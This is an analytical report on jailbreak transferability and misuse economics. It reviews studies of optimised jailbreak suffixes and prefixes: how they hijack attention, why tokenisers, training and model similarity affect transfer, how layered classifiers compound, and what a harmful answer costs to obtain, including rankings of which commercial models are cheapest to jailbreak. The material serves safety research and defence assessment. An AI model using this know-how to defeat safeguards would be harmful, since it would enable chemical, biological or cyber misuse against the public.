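In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of one suffix on two models. They removed parts of a prompt, measured how much this changed the model's prediction about the prompt's intent, and calculated each part's share of the total influence. In a bare request about building a bomb, the words "build" and "bomb" had 58% of the influence on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they added a suffix optimised on that model, the suffix had 63% and the two words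 had 15%. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the same suffix had only 35%, the two words had 26%, and the model refused.

Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its influence on the source model from 63% to 40%. Its effect therefore depends on the exact order of the tokens, as one would expect from overfitting. But these are single examples, and readable text may also lose its effect when reordered. A readable jailbreak in the same study lost influence on the larger model too, from 67% to 43%, so this fragility isn't limited to gibberish.

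*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* tested two kinds of attack on image classifiers. Changes to the input image could fool other classifiers as well as the one attacked. Changes to the numbers at an inner layer fooled the attacked classifier but showed little or no evidence of transfer. A text prefix enters through the input, so this result doesn't rule out transfer for prefixes, but it suggests that an effect that depends on one model's inner layers won't transfer to another model.

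### How a suffix works inside a model

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied why some suffixes are much more universal than others. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, using one harmful request for each. Most worked on more than 2% of 741 test requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

A few fixed tokens after the user's message mark the start of the model's reply. The suffixes worked mainly by influencing these tokens through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the marker tokens, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. They also copied what attention had delivered to those tokens in successful jailbreaks into failed attempts, most of which then succeeded.

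They measured how far a suffix dominates with

D = ⟨y_suffix, y⟩ / ‖y‖²,

where y is everything that attention adds at the last marker token in one layer, and y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. The values for all the tokens add up to 1. Optimised suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks.

More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance scores. In the layer that Ben-Tov and colleagues analysed most closely, the rank correlation was 0.55, which leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The blocking and copying interventions show that this route through the model causes the jailbreaks, but the evidence linking dominance to universality is only correlational.

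Similar suffixes seem to work this way in other models. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the marker tokens reduced attack success from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Even with a shared mechanism, a string that dominates one model may have little effect on another, because each model has its own attention weights. The fall in influence that Lin and colleagues saw on the larger Llama model fits this account, although they measured influence differently.

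These results may not apply to prefixes. A suffix sits right next to the marker tokens, but the whole request separates a prefix from them. A safeguard classifier also produces a verdict instead of a reply, so a string that defeats it may work differently.

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict whether a suffix will transfer. They used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones:

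v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless).

Here a is the list of numbers that represents a prompt at one layer. The push of a suffix is how far it moves a prompt away from the harmful end of this direction:

push = ⟨a_without suffix, v⟩ − ⟨a_with suffix, v⟩.

The team made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models. Of the suffix properties they measured, push best predicted success on new requests in all four. The similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation.

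Push also helped to predict transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5. With the other measures at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push was associated with about 3.8 times the odds of success. No measure significantly predicted transfer from Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2, probably because so few suffixes worked.

Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour push, to test whether it causes success. The share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best of six versions. The experiment involved only one model, so the evidence on transfer between models remains correlational.

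### Tokenisers

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model processes it, so two models with different tokenisers can receive the same string as different token sequences. This probably disrupts an optimised string more than readable text, because the optimised string's effect depends on particular tokens in a particular order.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared the vocabularies of six models by measuring the share of one model's tokens that also exist in another's. The average over all pairs was 49%, but the share for a given pair depends on which model's tokens are counted. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Qwen about 152,000, so even if Qwen's vocabulary contained all of Llama 2's, the shared tokens would make up 100% of Llama 2's vocabulary and 21% of Qwen's.

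Suffixes optimised on several models at once had a "token consistency" of 84.0% when another model's tokeniser split them, compared with 81.1% for suffixes optimised on one model. The paper takes this to confirm that using several models leads the search to patterns that hold up across different tokenisers. But if the percentages give the share of tokens that stay the same, a 20-token suffix would have about 3.2 altered tokens instead of 3.8, which seems too small a change to explain much of the difference in transfer.

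*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested suffixes that make models write longer answers. These suffixes aren't jailbreaks, so the evidence is indirect. Suffixes optimised on Qwen lengthened DeepSeek-R1's output by 260 tokens, while suffixes optimised on Llama didn't lengthen it. The paper suggests that this is because DeepSeek-R1 shares a tokeniser with Qwen. But OpenAI has its own tokenisers, and both kinds of suffix lengthened the output of its o3-mini model.

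A shared tokeniser isn't enough for transfer either. Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, which use the same one. Strings made on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 even though its tokeniser is different. Tokenisers may well affect how often a string transfers, but none of these studies tested this by changing only the tokeniser.

### Training data, refusal training and harm policies

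Some of the oldest evidence on the role of training data comes from text classifiers, which resemble safeguard classifiers more than chatbots do. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported short phrases that caused errors across many inputs and several models, but cautioned that those models were all trained on the same dataset. The phrases might therefore have exploited patterns in that data.

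*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) then tried such phrases on a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews. The phrases reduced its accuracy by 18% to 34%. In a separate test, phrases found on one type of neural network reduced the accuracy of another type by 14% to 51%. The phrases therefore partly transferred between classifiers that did the same job, even when the classifiers differed in training data or design.

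This is a reason to expect some transfer between two developers' safeguard classifiers, which also do roughly the same job. But the film-review classifiers only had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and they lacked the years of adversarial testing behind commercial safeguards.

The evidence on refusal training is stronger, because Meade and colleagues compared models that started from the same weights. They used three different methods to train the base version of Llama2-7B to refuse, all based on imitating example answers, and compared the resulting models with Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meta made from the same base using preference training. On five sets of harmful requests, the three imitation-trained models gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of requests, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none.

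The models therefore looked almost equally safe until the team attacked them with optimised strings. The attack often succeeded on the three imitation-trained models within its first few steps, but Llama2-7B-Chat was much harder to break. The team also tried strings optimised on 21 combinations of other models. Even the best of these hardly worked on Llama2-7B-Chat, while strings transferred well to one of the imitation-trained models.

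All four models had the same base and tokeniser, so their later training must explain the difference. Meta's version differed in both the amount and the kind of training, so the experiment can't isolate which aspect matters most. It also shows that how often a string transfers depends heavily on the target's robustness. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Suffixes from the more strongly aligned Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2.

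Another plausible reason is that developers have different harm policies, though no known public study has tested this. For example, a prefix that makes a dangerous biology question look innocent might pass Anthropic's classifiers but still trigger the first stage of OpenAI's system, which only checks whether a conversation is about biology.

### Models that resemble one another

If differences between models prevent transfer, similar models should be vulnerable to more of the same jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers from each model for every resulting prompt.

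They measured similarity using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then compared the lists from two models:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

where G and G′ are the sets of prompt and neighbour pairs for the two models. A value of 0.28 means that the lists share an average of about 44 neighbours out of 100.

The measure of transfer was how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

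The 380 pairs that Angell and colleagues count are 190 pairs drawn from the same 20 models, each counted in both directions. Their measure shows whether the strongest jailbreaks on the source model are the ones that work on the target, not how many work there, so a target could score highly while resisting nearly all of them.

To test whether similarity makes jailbreaks transfer, the researchers used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained it on its own refusals of harmful ones, which helped it keep its safeguards. The teachers received no harmful requests during this training. Similarity rose in every pair, with the largest rise from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours to 59. Jailbreaks that were strong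 on the student also became more successful on the teacher. This held for the existing jailbreaks, most of them readable, and for suffixes optimised on the student.

The experiment shows that distillation can make transfer more likely. It is weaker evidence that greater similarity is the reason, because distillation changes a model in many ways. Similarity levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute the difference to measuring similarity at only one layer.

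Distillation may also explain part of the 2023 results. Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so strings fitted to Vicuna may have worked better on OpenAI's models. That would fit their greater success on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, but nobody can check this explanation without access to comparable versions of the commercial models.

Results within model families are mixed. The lack of transfer between the two Llama 2 models seems to contradict the similarity account, but many of those strings barely worked on the models they came from. The suffix in Lin and colleagues' example worked on the smaller Llama 2 model and failed on the larger one, but it is a single case. Angell and colleagues didn't study Llama 2. Closely related models may share readable jailbreaks more reliably than optimised strings, though no study has compared the two directly across the same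 families.

A developer can also prevent transfer between nearly identical models on purpose. In *TrapSuffix* (also titled *Snare*), Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) added about 16 MB of weights to open models, which is about a thousandth of the size of a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each. They trained the added weights to make certain strings look promising to an attacker's search without leading to harmful answers. The average attack success rate fell below 0.01%.

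The previous section described a near-total lack of transfer between the original and altered models. The added training was an intervention, so it must have caused this lack of transfer.

### Several safeguards in a row

Most of these studies cover one model at a time, while a prefix aimed at a commercial service has to get past several safeguards. A prefix that defeats one developer's input classifier may still fail against another developer's refusal training or output classifier.

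Suppose someone tests a prefix on each layer of another company's system separately. It gets 80% of harmful requests past the input classifier, the main model answers 50%, and the output classifier allows 40% of the answers. If the three outcomes are independent, the share of requests that get through the whole system is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16.

These rates are invented, and the layers are unlikely to be independent. Vague or only mildly harmful requests may be more likely to pass every layer. In the following example, half the requests are mild and half are blatant, and each layer's average pass rate is the same as before.

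| Requests | Input classifier | Main model | Output classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild half | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Blatant half | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.286 |

The overall pass rate is now nearly 29% instead of 16%, but the blatant requests almost never get through. An average can therefore overstate how dangerous a prefix is for the requests that matter most.

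An attack that succeeds at one layer can also be more likely to fail at the next, which helps the defender, because a full and specific answer from the main model gives the output classifier more to detect. With the same three average pass rates, the overall rate could be anywhere from zero to 40%, the pass rate of the strictest layer.

The correct calculation multiplies the first layer's pass rate by the second layer's pass rate among requests that passed the first, and so on for each later layer. Testers also have to leave refusals out of the output classifier's rate, because a refusal contains nothing to block and counting it as a pass would make the classifier look weaker than it is.

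Defensive layers matter more for transfer than for an attack on the original system, because an attacker can adapt a prefix to that system's layers during the search. AISI's prefix for GPT-5 only had to beat the input classifier, so the search did not favour strings that would also keep Anthropic's system from flagging the answer.

Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers for a related reason. They argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that refusal training can't fully fix these flaws. A developer can update a separate classifier without changing the main model. Angell and colleagues didn't test this recommendation, and a separate classifier can have transferable weaknesses too.

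### Closed commercial systems

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on commercial systems, because measuring push or similarity requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't reveal. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on OpenAI's models, partly because they didn't know what filters or hidden instructions OpenAI used with them.

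It's therefore a conjecture that overfitting, tokenisers or harm policies would stop a prefix from transferring between Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. Transfer is also plausible, because the two companies want to block many of the same requests and their classifiers may have learned from similar examples. If both classifiers rely on the same superficial features of harmful text, a prefix that hides those features could beat both.

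Transfer looks least likely against Anthropic's newest system, because its probe reads Claude's internal activity. A prefix optimised on another company's system was not optimised against that activity. The result from image classifiers also suggests that internal representations differ enough between models to stop some attacks from transferring. But the probe is meant to detect harmful content that any model would have to represent in some form, so a prefix that disguised the content well enough might still get past it.

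A developer could test these explanations without a competitor's help by training several classifiers that differ in only one respect, such as the tokeniser, base model, training examples or harm policy, and trying the same prefix on each. Anthropic has already trained pairs of similar classifiers for its work on random serving, so it may have some of what the test needs.

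## What the two limits mean for large-scale misuse

A universal prefix would be a poor tool for large-scale misuse if it cost a lot to find, worked on only one developer's models and soon stopped working. How poor depends on how many harmful answers people get from it before the developer blocks it, and on what the same answers would cost them elsewhere.

### The cost of each harmful answer

A prefix that gives n harmful answers before the developer blocks it costs S for the search and u for each use, which gives

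cost per answer = S/n + u.

AISI's search against Anthropic's classifiers cost $330, which works out to $0.33 per answer over 1,000 answers or $33 per answer over 10, before adding u. The table also shows this calculation for $16,830, a hypothetical total that includes the cost of banned accounts.

| Answers before the developer blocks the prefix | $330 search | $16,830 search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $33.00 | $1,683.00 |
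| 100 | $3.30 | $168.30 |
| 1,000 | $0.33 | $16.83 |
| 10,000 | $0.03 | $1.68 |

The cost of use, u, includes failed attempts. If an answer costs five cents to generate and one in four is good enough to use, u is 20 cents. That adds about 60% to a cost of $0.33 but less than 1% to a cost of $33.

Lost accounts add little to u, because a finished prefix triggers far fewer flags than the search for it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran AISI's attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The resulting prefixes got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifier, depending on the Claude model. At five cents per flag, as in the account example, the highest of these flag rates, 8%, adds 0.4 cents per request.

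"Large-scale misuse" can mean many small crimes or one attack meant to kill many people, and the price of an answer matters more for the small crimes. A fraudster who earns a few cents per message can't afford to pay $16.83 for each one. But the classifiers screen for subjects such as biological weapons, so a fraudster has little need for a prefix that gets past them. A group trying to make a weapon might want only a hundred answers. At $168.30 each, they would cost $16,830, which is unlikely to stop a group that can pay for a laboratory. The skill needed and the risk of getting caught are probably bigger obstacles for such a group.

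### How long a prefix lasts

Patching limits n most directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before releasing the model. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks of up to hundreds of steps. With the safeguards running, the jailbreak let the model complete 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI added further mitigations, the model completed none. The drop to 0% shows that patching can work quickly, but it is little evidence about attacks OpenAI hasn't seen, because the company had seen this one and was trying to stop it.

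A patch against one string may leave similar strings working. Zhu and colleagues got 135 prefixes from a single run of AISI's attack. If a developer blocked them one at a time, and each prefix gave ten answers before it was blocked, the run would produce 1,350 answers. Even a $16,830 search would then cost $12.47 per answer. But prefixes from one run may have a lot in common, so a retrained classifier could block many of them at once.

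Developers also replace their models often. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the latest flagship models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. When they ran a second round two weeks later, three of the four companies had newer models.

A prefix may still work after a developer replaces the main model. Zhu and colleagues measured success rates of 92% to 100% on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all judged by the same classifier. The prefixes targeted that classifier, so changing the model behind it made little difference. Newer designs tie the classifier more closely to the main model. The classifiers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra read the main model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains them separately for each model, so replacing the model also replaces part of the safeguard. OpenAI also tests its later model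 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, but this covers only the jailbreaks it knows about.

Weak transfer makes each patch more damaging to the attacker. A prefix that works only on Anthropic's models is useless once Anthropic blocks it, whereas one that also worked on OpenAI's models would remain usable there until OpenAI blocked it too.

Sharing a prefix lowers the cost per answer, because more people can use it before the developer patches it. Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the prefix to the developer, who then takes a week to patch it. The prefix produces an average of 1,000 answers before discovery, regardless of how many people use it. During the following week, one person asking ten questions a day gets 70 more answers, while a hundred people asking at the same rate get 7,000. If the prefix cost $16,830 to find, each answer costs $15.73 for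 the single user and $2.10 for the group.

In this example, a shared prefix stops working in fewer days, since a hundred people reach 1,000 answers in one day and a single user takes a hundred days. But it gives more answers before it stops working, and the number of answers determines the cost. Public sharing also helps the developer, who can find the string in the same places as everyone else. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly for this reason, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the same ideas.

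### Which attackers the costs stop

AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may have fewer queries and less development time, and who would struggle to implement the attack. By that standard, the classifiers may be working as intended, even though AISI bypassed them. If an expert at a leading AI company needed weeks and AISI's help to reproduce the attack, someone with no background in machine learning is very unlikely to manage it alone.

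A well-funded group could overcome the same obstacles mostly by hiring. If a suitable researcher costs $5,000 a week and needs four weeks, labour adds $20,000 to the $16,830, for a total of $36,830. That is more than most individuals would spend, but it is small for a government or a large criminal organisation. Both the wage and the four weeks are assumptions, and four weeks is probably too short for a team without AISI's help.

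A state that can afford to search for a universal prefix may not need one, because it can also employ biologists or run its own models. A prefix probably helps most when a group has good engineers but lacks scientific expertise, or when an unskilled person gets the prefix from someone else.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects that someone using a model to build a weapon would need the model's help at many stages. It says serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if every turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially.

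The exponential growth depends on what happens after a block. If each turn passes with probability q and a single block ruins the whole task, the chance of completing k turns is

q^k.

At q = 99%, the chance of completing 100 turns is about 37%, and at 92% it is about 0.02%. But if the attacker can retry blocked turns, each turn takes 1/q attempts on average, so 100 turns at 92% take only about 109 attempts. The usefulness of an imperfect prefix for long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether the developer blocks only the flagged message or also restricts the account. OpenAI does both, and may move accounts that keep trying to a stricter configuration or suspend them.

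### Switching to a weaker target

An attacker who wants harmful information doesn't have to get it from the best-defended model. If several models can give a good enough answer, the cost that matters is the lowest one:

min over models i of (Sᵢ/nᵢ + uᵢ).

Making one model harder to jailbreak raises an attacker's minimum cost only if that model was the cheapest option. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how much worse the alternative models are.

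The best recent evidence on what the alternatives cost comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tested the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

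Each combination had to pass three rounds of tests for a given model and subject. It first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least half of 24 others. The last round used all 72 requests for that subject. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of these (75%) in at least one subject. This is a lower standard than the one in Anthropic's tests, which required detailed answers to every question.

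| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model, and Timm and colleagues think tailoring them would have produced even more universal combinations.

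The $58 and $278 are estimates of what a careful attacker would spend on queries. Leaving out a correction for combinations that are nearly the same, the estimate is

cost ≈ c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] / p,

where c is the average price of a request, s the share of combinations that pass a quick check on eight requests, and p the chance that a combination turns out to be universal. The 103 is the number of requests needed to confirm with reasonable confidence that a combination clears the 75% threshold. If s were 10%, an attacker would use 17.5 requests per combination on average. On Grok 4.5, where about one random combination in 16 was universal, that would make roughly 280 requests in all. AISI's search took over 2,000 times as many.

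These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the formula leaves out banned accounts. They also depend on the attacker's method. Skipping the quick check would raise the estimated cost for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions. The security company F5 also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its August 2026 ranking, in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*.

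The table probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, because the automated graders often missed successes. Compared with human judgements on 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it could only estimate a minimum cost. If a universal jailbreak exists among combinations of this kind, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least about $14,200 in any one subject.

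That minimum doesn't apply to other methods. Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, and they name AISI's attack as an example. They considered such attacks more effective against the best-defended models, but too expensive to run across their whole test. AISI's $330 search therefore doesn't contradict the $14,200 minimum. The two teams also tested different Claude models.

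The results also vary by subject, which matters for how far they support the argument from substitution.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

AISI's prefixes were meant for biological misuse and tested on it, but random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The FAR.AI results therefore give an attacker a cheap alternative to those prefixes for most subjects, but not for biology. Results for biology could also change with each release. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

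### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids most of the costs in the formula. No developer can ban their account, see their requests or patch their copy. So n has no limit, and u is mostly the cost of running the model. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

FAR.AI's own study is an example of this kind of substitution. Timm and colleagues needed hundreds of harmful requests and detailed answers to write a grading scheme, and they got both from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because proprietary models frequently refused. The study shows that a recent open-weight model will provide detailed answers on these subjects. Outside experts reviewed half of the requests, but the study didn't check whether the answers were accurate,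 so it doesn't show that a person could rely on them.

The value of a prefix for a well-defended model therefore depends on how much better that model's answers are than an open-weight model's. Few people have reason to pay for a search if an open-weight model can help them equally well, but a search may be worth thousands of dollars to an attacker who is stuck on problems that only the best closed models can solve. F5 reports that open models are catching up with closed ones in capability while remaining less secure. That trend would make prefixes less valuable over time and misuse easier.

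Attackers also don't always have to choose between a capable model and a vulnerable one. In AISI's tests, capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes improvements in safeguards to engineering effort rather than to the models' greater intelligence.

### What experts can do in hours

Skilled people can also find universal jailbreaks without an automated search for a prefix. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

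At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert time costs $1,200, or $1.20 per answer over 1,000 answers. The $16,830 automated search costs $16.83 per answer over the same number. Expert work can therefore be cheaper than an automated search that loses accounts, at least where the safeguards are weak enough to break in a day.

AISI's team had been testing the safeguards of the top AI companies for about two years, so a newcomer would take longer. Davies reported that the team's time to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express describes four AISI experts who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answered a request about anthrax. The newspaper withheld the chatbot's name, and the article doesn't mention whether the method worked on other requests.

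AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and after each one OpenAI tried to fix what AISI had found. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. It had help that an outsider wouldn't get, because OpenAI showed it the exact wording of the safety policy, the conversation monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they happened. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

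FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly after its release and found no universal jailbreak for cyber misuse or anything else. Its result most likely differs from AISI's because AISI's experts could adapt their attacks to what they learned, while FAR.AI used fixed combinations that it hadn't designed for this model. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to resist the jailbreaks that a less skilled attacker could assemble from public material. Experts with inside information can still break it quickly, and it is unknown how long they would need without that information.

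### Whether jailbroken answers are still useful

A cheap answer is of little use if the jailbreak has made the model worse at the task, as jailbreaks that disguise the question or the answer often do. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured this drop in performance for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions.

More capable models lost less accuracy on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. More capable models are better at decoding disguised text, which probably explains much of this difference.

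Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy at the highest thinking setting when Zhu and colleagues used optimised prefixes, picking one of their 135 at random for each question. They suspect the main model ignores the prefix and answers the question. Prefixes that were better at evading the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any more than the others.

Small losses of accuracy compound when a project depends on many correct answers. If a plan needs ten correct answers in a row and nobody can spot the mistakes, a loss of 2% per answer multiplies the chance of success by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. A loss of 7.7% multiplies it by 0.45, and a loss of 33.1% by 0.02. So an optimised prefix has an advantage over a jailbreak that disguises the question, even if both are equally likely to get past the classifier.

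The study probably somewhat overstates how useful jailbroken models would be in practice. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the questions and reported the best result. A real attacker couldn't tell which way was best without an answer key. The questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and all the models came from one company. The figures for getting past the classifier rest on only 25 harmful prompts. Even if all 25 get through, the true rate could be as low as about 89%.

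Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by an average of 40% on an agentic task. But in OpenAI's tests with blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreaks and tasks were different, so the loss on long tasks seems to depend heavily on which jailbreak the attacker uses. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on any loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

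### Evidence from real misuse

The optimised prefixes known to beat commercial classifiers come from researchers at AISI and the AI companies. Timm and colleagues list real misuse of AI models by individuals who planned shootings and bombings, a terrorist group that used models in its daily operations, and states that carried out cyberattacks. They don't connect any of these cases to an optimised prefix. One of their sources reports claims from a lawsuit, so not every case on the list is established fact.

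This list is background to a study of safeguards, not a survey of misuse, so it can't show that nobody has used an optimised prefix. Such use could also be hard to notice because a working prefix triggers few flags, and a developer that detects it may not announce it.

If attackers rarely use optimised prefixes, the main reason may be that easier targets are available, rather than cost or weak transfer. A person who can get the same help from a vulnerable commercial model for $58, or from an open-weight model with no search, has no need to send 660,000 queries to a well-defended one. The lack of known cases would then be due as much to these weaker models as to the best safeguards.
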